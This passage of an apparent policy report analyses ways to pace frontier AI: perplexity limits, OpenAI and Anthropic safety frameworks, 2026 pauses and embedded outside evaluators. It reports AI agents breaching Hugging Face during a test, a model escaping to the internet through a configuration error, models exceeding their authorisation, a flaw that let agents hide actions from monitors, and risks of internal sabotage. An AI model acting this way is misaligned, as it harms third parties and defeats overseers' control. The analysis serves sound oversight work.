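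Models can also become cheaper while their score stays flat. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its largest Claude 3 model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said did better on several benchmarks. A limit on perplexity does not stop a developer from reaching the permitted score with a smaller model and running many more copies of it.

The limit would have had more effect in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the limit would have ruled out the models that followed, including the one that solved open mathematics problems. It is less clear whether the limit would also have delayed those solutions. Mowshowitz notes that many things were improving at once, so lower perplexity may not have caused the mathematical ability.

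Pachocki argues for limiting pretraining because later stages build on it. He told Nature in 2025 that reasoning models "are rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*. The same article describes research suggesting that reasoning training helps models use what they already know but adds no new abilities. If so, post-training on a fixed base would eventually stop improving the model.

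Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, doubt that progress under a perplexity limit would stop soon enough. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems under the same limit. The historical test favours their view, since a base model of about GPT-4's quality supported far more progress than its abilities in 2023 suggested, but the test cannot show where that progress would have stopped.

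### Tokenizers and the small test set

Log-perplexity is an average per token, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models give the same 40-byte passage the same probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 10. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other's splits it into 13, their models score 1.0 and 0.77. The first score would suggest a model like GPT-3.5 and the second a model nearly ready to solve open mathematics problems, although both predict the passage equally well.

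*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a forum post that tested 19 models, found that tokenizers significantly affected perplexity comparisons between models. Manheim writes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would restrict Anthropic sooner.

The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes. In the example, both models would score about 0.36 *bits per byte*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that measure for future comparisons. Microsoft did not need it for MAI-Base-2 because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Comparisons also require a common test, but OpenAI's is private and Microsoft needed permission to use it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one for all the leading companies, but the third party would have to keep the text secret so nobody could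 train on it.

A change of tokenizer could also distort the historical test. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's score would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. If the score instead stayed at 0.91, the model would have improved by about 0.05, more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without the score showing it.

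The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test also covers only one company's code, and Pachocki says that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. These doubts weaken the claim that pretraining made no progress from 2023 to 2025 more than the claim that post-training greatly raised capability, because the second claim does not depend on OpenAI's test.

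### A limit on the score or on the computation

Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 shows how a perplexity limit differs from a cap on training compute. Microsoft pretrained the model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). If each chip averaged 40% of a peak rate of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the run took roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Suleyman told employees in October that the run used a quarter of the compute OpenAI had used for the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site citing Business Insider.

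That would put OpenAI's run at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore allow Microsoft's model and ban OpenAI's, even though Microsoft says their scores are in the same range. A perplexity limit would treat them almost alike. (Both the fourfold saving and the comparison of scores are Microsoft's own claims, and it has a commercial interest in both.)

A perplexity limit also does not loosen as training methods improve. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) describes a method in which a model first learns to predict groups of neighbouring tokens, then switches to single ones. In tests on a model with 10 billion parameters, the method reached the same loss two to three times as fast. A developer could use that gain to train a better model under a compute cap, but under a perplexity limit could only reach the permitted score with less compute.

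Larsen and colleagues warn that developers would keep discovering ways to train stronger models without using them, and could make a rapid jump if they broke or relaxed the limit. Someone might also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research into pretraining as well. In their analysis, this overhang of unused methods would be a little smaller than under a cap on all capabilities, because developers could keep improving post-training and the permitted models would not fall as far behind. They also argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the time gained beforehand.

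A developer can easily check perplexity by testing a model repeatedly during pretraining, and can stop before the model passes the limit. An outsider would need access to the model, perhaps through confidential computing, because power use and chip counts give only a rough idea of its score. Inspectors searching for hidden training runs would still have to look for computation, and they would have to find smaller runs as training methods improved.

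A dishonest developer could also make a model's score worse without making the model much less useful. If it lowered every probability by 10% and gave the remainder to tokens that never appear in the test, log-perplexity would rise by 0.105, so a model at 0.70 would seem to be at about 0.81. The model would still rank the other tokens in the same order, and the developer could later undo the change. Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

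They expect auditors to catch crude tricks by inspecting the training code and data and by trying to bring out hidden abilities. Legitimate changes would be harder to judge. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, which would make the usual score a weaker measure of its quality. Manheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

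The larger gap is still that a perplexity limit doesn't cover post-training and inference. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. The gap could also affect his suggested milestone. Post-training shapes the written reasoning that monitors read, so a limit that moved effort into post-training could change that reasoning while researchers were still building the monitors' successors.

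### Reactions from METR and other developers

METR staff welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for slowing development but thought it much better than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

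OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that agreeing on common limits would be very wise. Microsoft supported OpenAI's transparency and promised to keep reporting its own progress on a common test, but Suleyman's statement did not commit the company to any limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. (A model can improve its score by learning to predict common mistakes.)

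Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, had not published comparable scores. Mowshowitz reports that the company prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative. He thinks securities law may partly explain its silence, because it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period", which legally restricts public statements, until 14 December.

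The figures may already exist outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had recently investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that Anthropic removed some findings from the public version of the report. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, suspects that the full report includes perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information.

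Larsen and colleagues support even a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and they hope an agreed standard could later expand to cover post-training. They concede that the proposal might crowd out other measures, but think the benefit of a real standard would most likely outweigh this.

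Stein-Perlman would rather start by limiting the computation that companies spend on AI research, because a limit on finished models lets better methods accumulate. Manheim would first halt all training until developers had agreed on the rules.

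## Company safety frameworks in 2026: release held back while training and internal use continue

A common perplexity limit would need rival companies to agree. In the meantime, each company relies on its own safety framework, a policy that lists the safeguards a model needs at each level of ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment. In 2026 OpenAI chose to pause training twice, restrict part of one model and withhold another.

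### What OpenAI's levels restrict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research (which OpenAI calls self-improvement). In any of these areas, a model is rated High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it opens a new one. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

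| Level | Safeguards listed for release | Safeguards listed for large-scale internal use | Rule during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Against misuse | None | Security controls |
| High, cybersecurity | Against misuse | Against harmful actions by the model itself | Security controls |
| High, self-improvement | None | None | Security controls |
| Critical, all three | Covered by the halt | Covered by the halt | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

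The third row matters most for the order of limits. A model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The only specific response to a High rating here is tighter security, so OpenAI could still use the model throughout its research.

A model reaches the Critical level of self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (in four weeks, for example) and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If "several months" meant three, OpenAI would have produced about three more generations of models before it had to halt under that test.

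The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in April 2025, but expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Its leaders decide whether safeguards are good enough, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee. They can relax the requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

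### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

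Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company says this situation has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

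In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

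Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still choose to pause (Anthropic (2026)), but it has not promised to. Even in the cases the commitments cover, the evidence would be hard to get because companies keep their unreleased models secret. The policy links Anthropic's restraint to the conduct of its rivals, who have agreed to nothing in return.

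On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about these constraints to a commitment Anthropic would not keep. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Both points can be true. A promise that would have failed under pressure gave less protection than it seemed to, but people had still planned around it.

Anthropic's duties for models it uses internally are mostly to report on their risks. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can keep using the model in the meantime.

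### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also affected four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Fortune also reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later.

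A deployment limit could not have prevented this, because the agents were working inside the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports retrospective tests which suggest that the safeguards on its products at the time would have stopped the breach. If so, the company had stronger safeguards on the versions it sold than on the ones it was testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used and on the largest reinforcement learning runs. It had not monitored all the other runs in which a model could use tools.

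The next table sets out what OpenAI restricted after the breach.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response, July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Other work | Case by case, under new controls |
| Pause announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | After two weeks; the largest planned run on 28 August |
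| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | General access to its strongest cyber functions | Sale of the rest of the model, internal use, access for testers | Wider access for defenders to follow |
| Pause from 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal inference with the most capable models | Tests of OpenAI's own defences | 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, late September | Public release planned for October | Reportedly, further training of its base model | Still withheld on 18 November |

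### From the August pause to Astra's release

OpenAI described the August measure as a pause in reinforcement learning on models "intended for deployment". As described, the pause did not cover pretraining or research models that the company did not plan to sell. OpenAI presumably shifted some effort to this permitted work, though it also used the smaller runs to test its safeguards before starting the largest one.

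On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Work that met them could continue. By 18 August OpenAI had yet to move many tasks to more secure systems, and it was moving safety research first. It was also still rewriting the framework it had expected to update before a model became Critical (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

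OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. It began releasing the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The framework's halt therefore never completely stopped work on a confirmed Critical model, though OpenAI had delayed parts of the work while it wrote and met new requirements.

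At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and everyone else got a version designed to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

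A user who keeps trying could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59% (1 − 0.915^10). This is not an estimate of actual misuse, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors suspicious accounts. These controls restrict what customers can get from the model but do not remove the ability itself. A thief who copied the weights, or an employee with fuller access, would not face all of them.

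### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It later said that both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" restarted on 1 October (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*), so it had also stopped using the models internally. This 11-day stop was the broadest of the year. A limit on releases would not have covered training, evaluation or internal use.

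Even then, OpenAI needed strong models to repair its defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws before restarting. A ban on all internal use would have prevented this exercise, so a workable rule would need to exempt safety tests, with controls strong enough to contain them.

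OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted frontier AI training 22 days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). People would have noticed the return of a public product on the first day.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, in a story carried by Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes exceeded its authorisation. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, so good behaviour in one version did not carry over reliably to the next. The company reportedly kept the new model's base for further training, which would let it correct the behaviour without repeating the pretraining but would also preserve most of its investment in a more capable system.

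In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The same post says OpenAI first trains and tests models in isolation, with no live internet access, then has employees use them for practical work, and finally releases them. OpenAI carries out a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. Once employees use a model, it can have access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure, so the risk rises before release. IT之家 adds that a new control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

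Two outside testing organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have examined some of these protections. Their pilot review, published on 22 October, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

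### How a withheld model speeds up its successor

A company can still use an unreleased model to write code for the next one, run experiments, produce training data and grade other models' answers. Claude 3.5 Opus, which was not released, was reportedly used for the last two. Withholding a model may also free some of the chips that would have served customers. For example, if a company that uses 60% of its chips for customers and 40% for research moves to an even split, its research computation rises by a quarter.

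A hypothetical timetable illustrates how little a release limit might slow the next model. A company has just finished model A. Its successor, B, would normally take 12 months: eight of research and engineering, then four of training that can't be shortened. Using A makes the research and engineering go 1.5 times as fast.

| Rule for the first six months | B is ready after | Public experience of A before B is ready |
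|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.3 months | 9.3 months |
| A not released, but used internally | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| A neither released nor used internally | 11.3 months | 5.3 months |

The release limit alone does not delay B, and it gives the public six months less to learn about A. Keeping A out of the company's research delays B by two months. The difference would be smaller if research depended more on computation than on staff time, a question Whitfill and Wu could not resolve. Withholding A would also reduce the company's revenue, so it might later be able to buy fewer chips.

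Even the companies find it hard to judge how far this has gone. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold its policy then used for AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic's present threshold could also miss a large effect from AI research tools. One of its tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If the normal rate is ninefold a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI research tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace from what it would have been without them (3 × 3 = 9), but the test would not be met because the observed pace had not changed.

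Anthropic made this explicit in July. It reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration than a rising one. That is sensible for detecting runaway acceleration but less useful for deciding when to limit internal use, because by the time the trend rises, a company might be unable to keep up its pace of research without the tools.

Internal use could also make the successor less safe. Anthropic's policy warns that models used extensively inside AI companies might have opportunities to influence how developers train and deploy later systems, and to tamper with evidence about those systems' safety. Nobody outside the company would see a faulty safety test the way customers see a faulty product. The damage might appear only after the company had released the successor or used it to build another model.

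### The case for limiting release first

The case for limiting release first is strongest where the danger grows with the number of users. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it said its biological threat model involved many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Keeping the model from the public, or making it harder to jailbreak, addresses that risk directly. Internal use poses less of this danger because employees are far fewer and the company knows who they are.

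Release limits are also easier to apply selectively, and they are the easiest kind of limit to check. OpenAI could restrict Astra's advanced cyber functions and still sell the rest of the model, whereas it says securing its research systems came at great cost and delayed frontier research.

Staged access lets a company find problems while a model has a few hundred testers, before it has millions of users. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that misuse of an online model is relatively low-stakes because the developer can withdraw the model, and that people will probably notice small misuses before large ones happen.

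That reasoning supports gradual release more than a long ban, and it has since become weaker. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems might do serious damage the first time someone misuses it. OpenAI took a week to discover a breach by its own agents during one of its tests. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about stolen data or a weapon someone has already designed.

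### The case for limiting internal use first

The opposite order, limiting training and internal use before release, makes more sense where the danger comes from the model's own actions or from faster research. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the danger from automated AI research generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model, and came from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company. A release limit has no effect on that danger, because by the time a developer considers release, it has already trained the model and may have used it internally for months.

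The events of 2026 support this argument as it applies to cyber capabilities. The July breach and the September escape both happened before release, when developers know least about how a new model behaves, so safeguards required only at release come too late for models of this kind. Two incidents do not establish that internal use is always more dangerous than public access, since companies can investigate their own incidents more easily than misuse by strangers and may therefore find more of them.

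The main objection is that a company that kept its best model out of its own research would fall behind competitors that did not, and those competitors could hide what they were doing. This concern about competition was also behind Anthropic's change in February, and it applies more strongly to internal use than to release, because a company can see what its competitors are selling.

A ban on internal use would also hold back safety research, which needs access to the strongest models. OpenAI's practice since the breach suggests a narrower rule: a developer may use a model internally only after a safety review, and only with isolation and monitoring. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% overhead, which is a large burden but far smaller than that of stopping the work.

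Such a rule would still need someone other than the developer to check it. OpenAI conducts the reviews between its three stages itself, and both companies' leaders decide whether their own safeguards are adequate. METR and Redwood's pilot shows that outsiders given access can find weaknesses that a company missed. Amodei's pacing plan would begin by basing outside evaluators inside the companies.

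## Amodei's pacing plan: outside evaluators, then company limits, then a treaty

METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's systems for a limited time, but Amodei wants outside evaluators to stay inside every leading AI company. This would be the first step in *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He took the term from Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The prisoner's dilemma is that every company might prefer a general slowdown, but one that slows alone loses ground to the rest.

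### The three steps of September

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for acting now because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

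| Step | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluators inside companies | Nothing directly | Each company's consent |
| 2. Coordination among companies in democracies | The rate of "unchecked" AI progress | Evaluators to check compliance; government support |
| 3. Coordination with authoritarian governments | Not yet specified | A way to check another government's compliance |

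The evaluators in step 1 would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Growth in capabilities would slow only at step 2. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, reports that Amodei suggests limits on training compute, on the kinds of training run and on the use of AI to improve AI. Companies might also agree on checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trains it further or releases it.

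Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order. His main claim about their dependence is that evaluators make later promises verifiable.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. The next table combines the accounts in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes the essay.

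| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, as well as at release | Publishes regular risk reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government or licensed outsiders; power to block training, internal use or release | Lets outsiders review parts of its risk reports |
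| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Admitted METR in October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks; paused general release of new frontier models |

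For the last principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, which, like Pachocki's perplexity limit, have no values yet.

The speed limit is more definite. Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without humans. The waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Both his version and Anthropic's would exempt safety work.

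How much the wait slows a developer depends on how much the new model would have helped, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the successor by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. (This assumes that the research would not be finished before the wait ends.)

| Length of wait | Delay if research would be 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
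|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 81 days |

Anthropic's own rule would therefore slow it down very little today, unless its new models are far better at research than the ones they replace. Even a 90-day wait is a mild restriction while people do much of the work, but it would matter much more if research became almost fully automated. Suppose each model could build its successor in a week, but the model before it could not build that successor. A developer could then produce about 17 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

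The law would also have to define "much more capable", or a developer could make a series of small improvements, none of which started the clock. The exemption for safety work would be hard to police because many techniques improve both safety and capability, a problem the MIRI treaty also has.

Anthropic's other measures include moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and fixing over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently. The pause on releases has no end date and will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse, but the company can use a new model in its own research after two weeks, so customers may wait longer than researchers, as at OpenAI.

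### Why observation comes first

A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sensibly promise to slow down if its rivals do, but only if it can check whether they have. Lawfare quotes one leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. Anthropic's own commitments to delay also depend on evidence about its competitors. Evaluators working in several companies might supply that evidence without revealing trade secrets. METR could eventually do this because it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither agreement seems to provide for it.

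Starting with evaluators is also convenient, because a company can admit them without its competitors' agreement, as Anthropic did, and without slowing its work. But for the same reasons, a company can take this step without going on to the later ones.

There is a separate argument for putting evaluators inside companies instead of sending them finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone. (Apollo offers such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

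### The access evaluators have received

Anthropic announced METR's access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

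Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also an evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such outside business ties.

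In September, Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

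The fourth assessor, Apollo, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and to staff OpenAI has authorised. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so. OpenAI may withhold evidence for reasons such as security, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

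Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

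The number of evaluators also limits what they can find. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

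### Whether observation has led to limits

The best test so far is a separate METR investigation that began before the embedded programme. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

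These findings bear on Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a doubled pace of AI progress as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold also seemed to have been crossed.

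So outsiders found something important that the public would probably not have learned otherwise. METR published both documents on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised new safety measures the same day. Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day rule 25 days later. METR's work may have influenced those decisions, but nothing obliged Anthropic to act on it. Even a confirmed doubling would require a delay under Anthropic's policy only if the conditions about competitors were also met.

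OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after escapes by its own agents and before its embedded assessors arrived. So far, incidents have done more than evaluators to bring about limits, although evaluators have been inside the companies for only a few weeks.

Redactions make it harder for what evaluators observe to influence anyone outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a serious problem for any limit on automated research, because the evidence that would justify the limit could also help rivals automate their own work. A confidential report to a regulator could reduce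 the problem, but it would not let a competitor judge for itself whether to slow down.

SALT gives only limited reason for optimism about this sequence. The superpowers adopted monitoring rules and launcher limits in the same agreements, so neither had to hope that one would lead to the other.

### Antitrust and the second step

American companies could break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including simple deals between competitors to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

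Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify a pacing agreement as an output restriction, in which case a safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal. An agreement to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be much safer legally, but it would lack the coordinated limit that makes the second step useful.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, but only partially, according to the firm. Amodei suggests government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules, and Congress could also create a specific exemption. Lawfare argues that companies unsure of what antitrust law allows may avoid even lawful cooperation on safety.

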